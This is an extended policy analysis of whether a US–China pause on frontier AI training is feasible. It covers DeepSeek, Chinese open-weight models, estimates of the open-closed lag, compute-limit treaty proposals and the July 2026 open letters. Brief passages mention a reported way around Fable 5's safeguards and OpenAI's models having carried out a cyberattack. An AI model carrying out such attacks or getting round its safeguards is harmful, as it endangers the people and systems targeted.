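Opponents of AI legislation in the United States had argued that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us". In an interview with ChinaTalk in early February 2025, Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct". But he also worried about the dangers of the systems his own company was building and looked for a way to allow for caution.

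His answer was to restrict China's supply of chips. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be ahead, but if the two countries were level, neither could stop without falling behind. One law could bind all the companies within the United States, but he saw no authority that could bind both countries. He was sceptical of cooperation with China, though he thought governments should try it.

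Amodei denied that DeepSeek's success showed chip controls had failed. He argued that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that they could still stop it from getting millions, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade much more easily than $10 billion or $100 billion. He also believed the chips DeepSeek had showed that the controls were adapting. H800s had been legal to sell to China until October 2023, and weaker H20s were still legal. He thought any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules.

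Amodei's plan amounts to a short American pause, made possible by a lead over China. He hoped that well-enforced controls might give the United States and its allies a "commanding and long-lasting lead", including in military power, but that goal gives the Chinese government good reason to distrust any later American offer to slow down together. He could answer that Beijing would negotiate more seriously if it were behind, and he did hope that the United States would eventually lead talks on international rules from a position of strength. DeepSeek's releases don't show which effect would be larger.

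He was less concerned that DeepSeek had published its weights. He told ChinaTalk that open weights were mostly "a red herring", and that he would have written nearly the same essay if DeepSeek had offered V3 only through an API. This is correct for the argument about a race, because a closed Chinese model would have been just as much of a rival.

Publishing the weights mattered more for safety. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's bioweapons tests and had no safeguards at all against producing information that is hard to find elsewhere. He did not think current models were truly dangerous in this way, but thought models might become so later in 2025 or in 2026. DeepSeek could not add safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded.

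### The same release as a reason to cooperate

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, discussed DeepSeek in its first newsletter of 2025. It accepted that R1 was about as good as o1 and far cheaper. It concluded that the United States might be unable to keep others from catching up, and that an arms race might therefore be pointless. It wanted the United States and China to reduce the risks of AI, ideally together but separately if necessary. It did not ask for a new pause in that issue.

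Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in March that the rational American response was to collaborate. They were replying in part to Amodei, whose essay they cited as an example of calls for the United States to win the race.

If a rival can match a new model within months, a company that neglects safety to release first gains a lead of only those months. But a short lag also makes it riskier to stop alone, because the rival needs only those months to catch up. Someone who accepts both points should oppose a long pause by the United States alone and support one that includes China.

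Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, was about to present the first *International AI Safety Report* in Paris when he said that DeepSeek had "accelerated the race, and this is not good for safety". Espansione TV carried his remarks in Italian on 7 February. Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, reported his warning that an arms race set off by panic over DeepSeek could increase the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bengio was criticising the reaction as much as the model. OpenAI's quick release of o3-mini is consistent with his account, although the company may have planned to release it then anyway.

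PauseAI, an international campaign group, had already argued that no country or company could be expected to halt training for long if others carried on, so a pause had to be global and under a treaty. The page making this argument refers to the two summits after the British one of November 2023 as still to come, so PauseAI probably wrote it long before R1. The objection that China would continue was therefore already a premise of the group's proposal.

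### The Paris summit

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that had begun in Britain. The first two had concentrated on safety, but France shifted the emphasis to "action", which in practice meant getting people and companies to use AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

Some people hoped the summit would draw Chinese companies into safety commitments. At the previous summit, in Seoul, companies had made voluntary promises about their most capable models, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among them. In late January the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested that more Chinese companies could join in Paris and help lay the groundwork for an international consensus. These promises were much weaker than a pause, but they would have tested whether companies like DeepSeek would accept any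 common rules.

PauseAI organised protests in several countries to make safety the summit's main focus again. Its British campaigners asked the leaders to agree an "AI Pause Treaty", according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. A draft of the summit's statement, leaked the week before, contained little about safety regulation.

On 11 February, JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Spectator's *Read*). He warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry, which Adamson and Madhani (2025) took as a rebuke to European efforts to limit AI's risks. Europe's rules let companies train models of any size as long as they meet certain duties. If the American government objected even to those rules, it was not going to accept a halt.

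Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, the day R1 came out and a week before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek gave his administration a vivid example to support a policy it had already chosen.

More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not, according to The Washington Times (2025). China signed, but the statement was not binding, so this is slight evidence that China would accept limits on training. Still, people who said that China would never agree to restraint had to explain why the United States, rather than China, refused to sign.

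### Whether a Chinese model makes a pause infeasible

The argument from DeepSeek is that a pause is infeasible because a Chinese company published a near-frontier model. Its strength depends on who is supposed to pause.

American inspectors could enforce a halt in the United States as easily after R1 as before it. They have no access to Chinese data centres, so a wider halt would need China's consent and some method of checking. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its final run, the 2,048 chips it used would take about 11 months to match the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and four and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The reported 50,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months if they were all as fast as the H800, but the H20s among them are slower. Inspectors would therefore need to find clusters of tens of thousands of chips to enforce a high limit, and much smaller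 clusters if the limit were low or fell as methods improved.

R1-Zero is a harder case for compute limits. DeepSeek achieved the model's large gain in mathematics with 512 chips in just over eight days. A run of GPT-4's size would need more than 100 times as much chip time, so a limit meant for such runs would not apply to R1-Zero. Once V3's base weights were public, anyone with a few hundred chips and enough skill could attempt something similar without first training a base model. A regulator could also count the compute used to train the original weights, as the European Commission does, but V3 and R1 together would still have fallen well below GPT-4's estimated total.

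Advocates of a treaty acknowledge such problems. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international body to enforce a ban on large training runs. He conceded that it would be difficult to verify compliance and to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

The success of a halt depends even more on China's participation. If the United States stopped alone, the halt would delay dangerous systems only until Chinese laboratories built them. Amodei estimated that V3 matched American models that were seven to ten months older. By that estimate, a six-month American pause would have left DeepSeek one to four months behind, even if it had kept up its pace with no new American work to learn from. The gap was smaller in reasoning models, where R1 followed the preview of o1 by only four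 months. A six-month pause might have ended the American lead there, and a pause of several years would almost certainly have ended it everywhere. This was the opponents' strongest argument, but it does not apply to a halt that China also observes.

DeepSeek had a larger effect on acceptance of a pause, because it gave American politicians who feared losing to China a new reason to reject any limit. Amodei thought that two competing superpowers would stop only if they saw truly convincing evidence that AI threatened them both, and that current arguments were nowhere near strong enough. He told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence was their "number one task". He had also heard that American officials who raised AI safety with China had met little interest, though he had not been at the talks. His account is relevant evidence about China's willingness to pause, but DeepSeek's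 decision to publish a model is not, because a company can publish everything it makes and still obey a treaty that its government signs later.

The release is also weak evidence of how many organisations could train at the frontier. By Amodei's count, three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models before DeepSeek's release, and one Chinese company joined them after it. This is one executive's estimate, but he knew the competition well, and if he was right, two governments could still regulate every company that could train such models. Once DeepSeek had published a detailed account of its method, many more organisations could have afforded to repeat V3's final training run at the price DeepSeek gave, but they would have ended up with a model that was already free to download.

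## Qwen, Kimi and the shift of open releases to China

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Meta's Llama was still the most downloaded family of open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen overtook it that September, and by then several other Chinese companies were publishing models close to the frontier. Opponents of a pause could now cite several competitors outside American law. In late 2025, advocates of stopping AI development began proposing much tighter controls on chips and research than those in the pause letter.

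### How Qwen overtook Llama

A derivative is a model made from another, usually by fine-tuning or compressing it. In September 2026 the Spanish technology site Xataka reported that the Hugging Face library held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as of Meta's models. The number comes from Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes. By the same count, Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama alone, and people were adding about 200 a day.

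Alibaba claimed twice as many derivatives, and 3 billion downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared the download claim with Hugging Face's figure of 2.045 billion for 2026. Alibaba may have included other sites, such as its own ModelScope. It leads on either figure, since Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The number of derivatives also depends on how they are defined. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 if it included every model whose uploader had tagged it with Qwen's name.

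*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter method. It followed about 1,500 language models and counted a derivative only if its uploader named the base model and it had more than five downloads. It excluded copies merely repackaged to run on a laptop. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, several months before R1.

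Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, covered 119 languages and ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. Alibaba had restricted some Qwen 2.5 models to research, but it published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Llama's adoption levelled off.

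Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests can add many downloads by fetching the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one.

The figures are weak evidence about whether governments could pause frontier training, because the most downloaded models are far below the frontier. They are more relevant to a ban on releasing weights. If the US government had stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2 in 2023, outside developers would have lost one of the main models they built on. By 2026, most of them had already chosen Qwen, which would have remained available under a purely American ban.

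### Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek

Alibaba led in small models, but smaller companies released many of the strongest large models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiled three of these companies alongside Qwen.

Moonshot AI, a start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The mixture-of-experts model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Moonshot designed it mainly for programming and operating other software. Later that month, Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University and had some state funding, released GLM-4.5, a more general-purpose model. DeepSeek continued to update V3 and R1, and had 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters.

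None of them kept a lead for long. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, publishes a monthly list of the ten open models that process the most tokens. DeepSeek's share of the tokens on that list fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. By then the phone maker Xiaomi had taken 27.2% with a model it had released in December. A government that hoped to stop Chinese open releases by persuading one company would have had to persuade another within months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the centre of a larger dispute in July 2026.

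### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Meinhardt and colleagues found that commercial motives came first in Chinese developers' decisions to release open models. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, and a company that builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's computers to run it. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no cloud business, so they work with other providers and set up models on clients' premises. All three developers give away their models and hope to sell something else, but it is still uncertain whether this will make money.

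Researchers at these companies also want credibility abroad, and a model that anyone can examine gives them more of it than a claim in a press release. Competition was another reason to release models openly. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. It went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

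The Chinese government has supported open-source AI since at least its 2017 development plan. It also uses open models in its diplomacy, contrasting them with American export controls. But Meinhardt and colleagues describe this support as mostly indirect, through education, research funding and computing infrastructure, and think DeepSeek received little direct government help before it became famous.

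These motives make open release less permanent than it looks. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, which is larger than any of the open Qwen3 models, only through an API. According to TNW, Alibaba has also said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. TNW reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Meinhardt and colleagues had already suggested that a serious accident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open releases quickly.

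Chinese companies publish open models only while it serves them and their government allows it, so the claim that they will publish regardless of what anyone else does is too strong. A government that can cut off foreign access could also order its companies to obey a limit on training, though nothing in its support for open models suggests that it wants one.

### The Action Plan and gpt-oss

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, between the releases of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The plan praised open models because they let start-ups avoid depending on a single supplier and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also argued that the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values" because such models could become global standards. It left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly, but promised researchers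 and start-ups better access to computing power.

This was a change of emphasis from the 2024 NTIA report, which had advised the government to monitor open models for danger. Once open release became part of the competition with China, a pause looked worse to Washington because it would also hold back the American models meant to displace Qwen. The same plan recommended exploring location verification in chips to keep them out of rival countries. Inspectors could use much the same technology to enforce a pause.

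On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It had postponed them in July to run more safety tests, saying it could not take the weights back once they were released. Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI also wanted its models to be clearly better than the Chinese ones released that month.

In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. But only three of those 22 scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines standard tests. By May 2026, people had downloaded gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times, six times as often as any other model of similar size.

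OpenAI kept its strongest model closed. GPT-5, released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, against 141 for the open model. OpenAI had also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber misuse to test how dangerous it could become, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. It noted that existing open models, including Chinese ones, already scored close to this version on most of the biology tests. That is a reasonable argument about one release, but it considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, and every later developer can repeat it.

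### How far open models trail

Many arguments about a pause rely on an estimate of the open-closed lag, the time open models take to match the capability of closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. Its estimate for the first five months of 2026 was four months. Both estimates use its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. The average gap on the index was about 7 points in the earlier estimate and 8 in the later one.

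The lag in months is hard to reconcile with the gap in points. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. Individual models can also appear further behind than the average. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months before, so on these scores Kimi was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, and Kimi K2.6's range of 148 to 159 includes the central score of GPT-5.5, released three days later. Counting overlapping ranges as ties therefore gives a much shorter lag than comparing central scores.

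*How far behind are open models?* distinguishes between measuring the lag backward and forward. Looking back means finding when a closed model first performed as well as today's best open model. Looking forward means asking when an open model will match today's best closed one. Only the backward-looking question can be answered now, and the answer includes only gaps that open models have already closed.

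In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with an earlier closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't show when an open model would reach that score.

Lags also vary by subject. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI later made a similar estimate.

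| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, general index | 3.4 |
| AI Security Institute | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |
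| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 on average, 4 to 14 |

The last row differs from the first partly because Chinese models were not always the best open ones. Lambert and Brand date the Chinese models' lead over American open models on Chatbot Arena to December 2024. The average open-closed lag is therefore not enough on its own to estimate how soon China would catch up after an American pause.

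### A lag when the frontier stops

All these measurements come from a period when closed laboratories kept improving their models. If those laboratories stopped, open developers might catch up in four months, the length of their lag, and then take the lead, but that would depend on why they were behind.

Suppose that, on an invented index, the best closed model scores 100, the best open model scores 92, and both gain 2 points a month. The open model is four months behind when the closed laboratories halt.

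If open developers make all their progress independently, they reach 100 after four months and 116 after a year. If half of their progress comes from following the leaders, their pace might drop to 1 point a month, and they would reach 100 after eight months and 104 after a year. If they can only copy, they might reach 100 and stop there. The measured lag before the halt is four months in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

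Open developers have learned from the leaders. Many Chinese laboratories started with models based on Llama, and anyone with access to a closed model can try to distil it. A halt would not remove these sources at once, because the closed models would still be on sale. But open developers would get no stronger models to imitate, and nobody would have shown them which method works next. However, DeepSeek developed its own way of training R1, and its engineers would still know how to do research if OpenAI paused. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. Nobody has therefore observed what a Chinese developer does without a leader to follow, and the record can't settle how much this independence matters.

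The lag is more useful for predicting what would happen just after a halt. If American laboratories stopped training but Chinese ones did not, open models would probably match the best American models within a year. So if a government paused closed models only once they were dangerous, a downloadable model with similar abilities would probably follow soon afterwards, unless open developers stopped too, in which case the lag would no longer matter.

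### New proposals in late 2025

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had called in 2023 for a worldwide cap on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. The book goes further and suggests that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. It also proposes making it illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

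The ban on publishing research addresses a problem made obvious by open releases such as DeepSeek's, which included both a model and a detailed account of how to make one. The model does not become more capable after release, but the account helps other developers train the next one for less money. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a halt to prevent superintelligence, so they had more reason to worry about the published methods than about most published weights.

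The Future of Life Institute took a simpler approach in the statement it released on 22 October. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The statement does not mention weights, compute or a date, which protects it from the objection that capable models are already public, because nobody claims that Qwen or Kimi is a superintelligence. But any government that adopted the prohibition would still need to choose a measurable limit so that inspectors could check whether a training run complied.

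In November, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to register them and accept monitoring. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

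The limit is a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, the pause letter's starting point. Whether recent open models would have been legal depends on which of the two thresholds is used. The compute figures below are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
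| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

A permanent limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed all four open models, though each is far more capable than GPT-4. MIRI's limit would have forbidden all four. It would catch much smaller models too. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest published Qwen3 model implies about 36 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter version on the same amount, it used:

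6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That model runs on a good laptop, and a rule this strict would make it illegal to train it again. The pause letter had called for a handful of companies to wait. This rule would cover many more developers, including some that nobody considers dangerous, and would give far more of them a reason to oppose it.

People could keep the models they already had. At 8 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so someone could run the model on them without registering any chips. Even under the book's stricter limit, eight chips would hold a version compressed to 4 bits. This fits the draft's aim of preserving access to current applications, but also means the agreement would do little about misuse of published models.

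### Scarce chips and falling compute needs

The proposals depend on the claim that large training runs still need many specialised chips, which a few companies make and governments can track. The Chinese open models mostly support this claim. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the popularity of mixture-of-experts designs in China partly to the chip shortage caused by American export controls. Training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 3.3 million chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. That is more than two months on 2,000 chips, which a well-funded start-up could manage but a hobbyist could not. The same run would take 23 years on 16 unregistered chips.

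The objection is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every nine months, the rate Matthew Barnett used in 2023, developers could match Moonshot's model within MIRI's limit after just under two years. After about three and a half years, a violator could train an equally capable model on those 16 chips in one year. Better chips would make this possible sooner unless the agreement also covered their production.

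This explains why both the book and the draft try to restrict research. Their supporters can argue that progress would slow anyway, because the agreement would forbid the large experiments researchers need to find out which ideas work at scale. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's record suggests that a laboratory short of chips can still find important efficiency gains. A ban on research would also be hard to enforce, for the reasons Barnett gave. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that new development methods could weaken their agreement.

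Published weights create a further difficulty for them. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would have used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips had worked as fast as they did on V3, though they probably worked more slowly. That run, which greatly improved the model's ability in mathematics, was therefore close to the limit. Running at half their peak speed, 16 unregistered H100s could perform 10²³ operations in under five months. Training takes much more memory than running a model, so a violator with so few chips would need a smaller base model or a shortcut such as LoRA. Still, every stronger base model published before an agreement would give violators a better starting point.

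## Kimi K3 and the two open letters of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone would soon be able to download. American officials began discussing limits on such models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies asked the government not to restrict open models, and on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked it to help create ways to slow the development of frontier AI. OpenAI backed both requests, while Anthropic backed only the second.

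### A closed model for eleven days

The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Moonshot's K2. Moonshot at first offered the model only through its own service. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on Hugging Face, showed a countdown to the release of the weights on 27 July.

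Until then, the Chinese government could still have used its authority over Moonshot to keep the model closed. The US government had no such authority. On 24 July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Moonshot released the weights on schedule three days later.

Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Just holding them in memory takes 20 H100 chips, more than the 16 that MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would have let people own without registering them. Few individuals could run K3 at home, but seven companies were soon offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot's licence requires any business that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with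 Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

### The options in Washington

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have meant that Americans needed a licence to access their models. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

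The New York Times reported that the options now included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Moonshot would have had little time to do so, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and a government order took it offline three days later for several weeks.

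Most of these measures would have restricted the use of Chinese models in the United States, not their training. Tom's Hardware wrote that an outright ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would have been easier to enforce on K3 than on a model that runs on a laptop, because most people who want to use K3 need a data centre, and cloud companies would have complied. But it would have slowed Moonshot's next training run only if the company lost American customers or suppliers as a result.

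After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration dropped the idea for now and turned to making American models more competitive. It was also preparing a framework that would have companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release. On 5 August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted an observer who said restrictions on Chinese models were a separate dispute, still under negotiation.

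### The companies' letter of 24 July

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a three-page letter that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed on 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The number of signatories doubled to 50 within a day, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives the number as 235 on 2 August, and a copy of the letter from later that month lists about 270.

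The signatories argued that open models let businesses and universities build on AI without training their own models or depending on one supplier. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They did not mention China, K3 or limits on training.

They conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought a ban was the wrong response, because people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects many users.

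The letter gives no test for when a restriction stops being premature. The signatories wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is a reasonable standard for a product that its maker can recall. But an open model cannot be withdrawn after release, as the signatories had just admitted, so regulators who wait for demonstrated harm can only use the experience to stop the next model. The letter also calls for rigorous evaluation, which would avoid this problem if done before release, but the signatories did not say what should happen to a model that did badly.

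Their argument about outside scrutiny is better, though such scrutiny does not always require publishing the weights. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, relayed Neil Chowdhury's point that a developer can let researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online. Mowshowitz thought this could be a good compromise, provided that nobody repeated Meta's 2023 mistake of sending download links to many people.

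The letter also defends distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. It leaves "unlawful efforts to extract value" from closed models to targeted legal and commercial rules. Distillation matters for a slowdown because it is one way a follower keeps up with a leader.

Hugging Face's defenders had turned to an open Chinese model that month after closed models refused to help. Supporters of open weights took this as proof that defenders need such models, but many who wanted a slowdown thought it mattered more that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a 37-member group that develops open tools for defenders. Dean Ball, who worked on strategy at OpenAI, thought the main division in AI policy was between people who considered the letter the most important event of that week and people who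 considered the attack more important, and he thought it was obvious which group was right.

### Anthropic's statement of 27 July

By Monday 27 July, Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that had not signed. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the company would not stop until it had "kneecapped" open source. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, thought Anthropic was protecting its business.

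Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that night. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He had two main fears and thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would address neither.

The first danger was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger did not depend on whether the weights were public. The worst case might be a model that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

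Amodei's second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would pursue goals their developers had not intended. He accepted that open models could be riskier, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that legitimate American businesses were unlikely to carry out such attacks, so a ban on business use would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

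He proposed three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should act against "industrial-scale" distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not past them. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

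If Amodei was right about distillation, his second measure implies that Chinese developers who depended on American models would stall soon after American laboratories paused, though he did not spell this out. But even if the accusation against Moonshot was true, K3's release does not show how much the company depended on American models.

The testing proposal affects open models more than Amodei's statement makes clear. A company whose closed model fails a test can add filters, monitor its customers or limit access to a vetted group, but a company that publishes weights can't rely on these measures. Amodei hoped that new training methods might make open models safer. Unless they do, the same test will block some open releases while similar closed models go on sale. This is consistent with opposing a ban on open models "as a category", but for developers of the strongest open models, the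 effect might be much the same as a ban.

Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He found the statement ambiguous because Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous abilities, and the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Amodei admitted that testing "would need to be global", so the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Without China, an American testing law could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed requiring models to pass tests before entering the American market. This requirement has the same weakness Amodei saw in a ban, because it would affect a bank or a hospital but not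 someone planning an attack.

He agreed with the companies that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions in advance.

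The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. Amodei's statement does not necessarily contradict the report, because a company can ask for action against Chinese laboratories without asking for a ban on open weights. But the report does make his position look closer to the officials' plans than the opening of his statement suggests.

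### What Anthropic had argued in June

Six weeks earlier, on 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order.

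Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company examined a report it believed was the basis of the order and found that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It objected that this capability was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Around 100 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders.

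The Next Web pointed out that the companies' letter makes much the same argument, that when a capability is available elsewhere, restricting one model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. When the developer of GLM-5.2 released the model on 13 June, it cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American AI.

Anthropic's two statements are compatible, though. In June it wanted to keep selling a model it still controlled, and it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. In July it asked for mandatory tests, which could be part of such a process.

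The June argument is a bigger problem for the testing plan itself. Suppose a regulator blocks only models that add a danger not already available elsewhere. Once one developer releases a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, every other developer can say that its own model adds nothing new. The regulator could restore the standard by withdrawing the first model if it were closed, but not if it were open. A single open release from a country outside the testing system could therefore lower the standard for everybody, which is a stronger reason for global testing than any Amodei gave.

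### "Pacing the Frontier"

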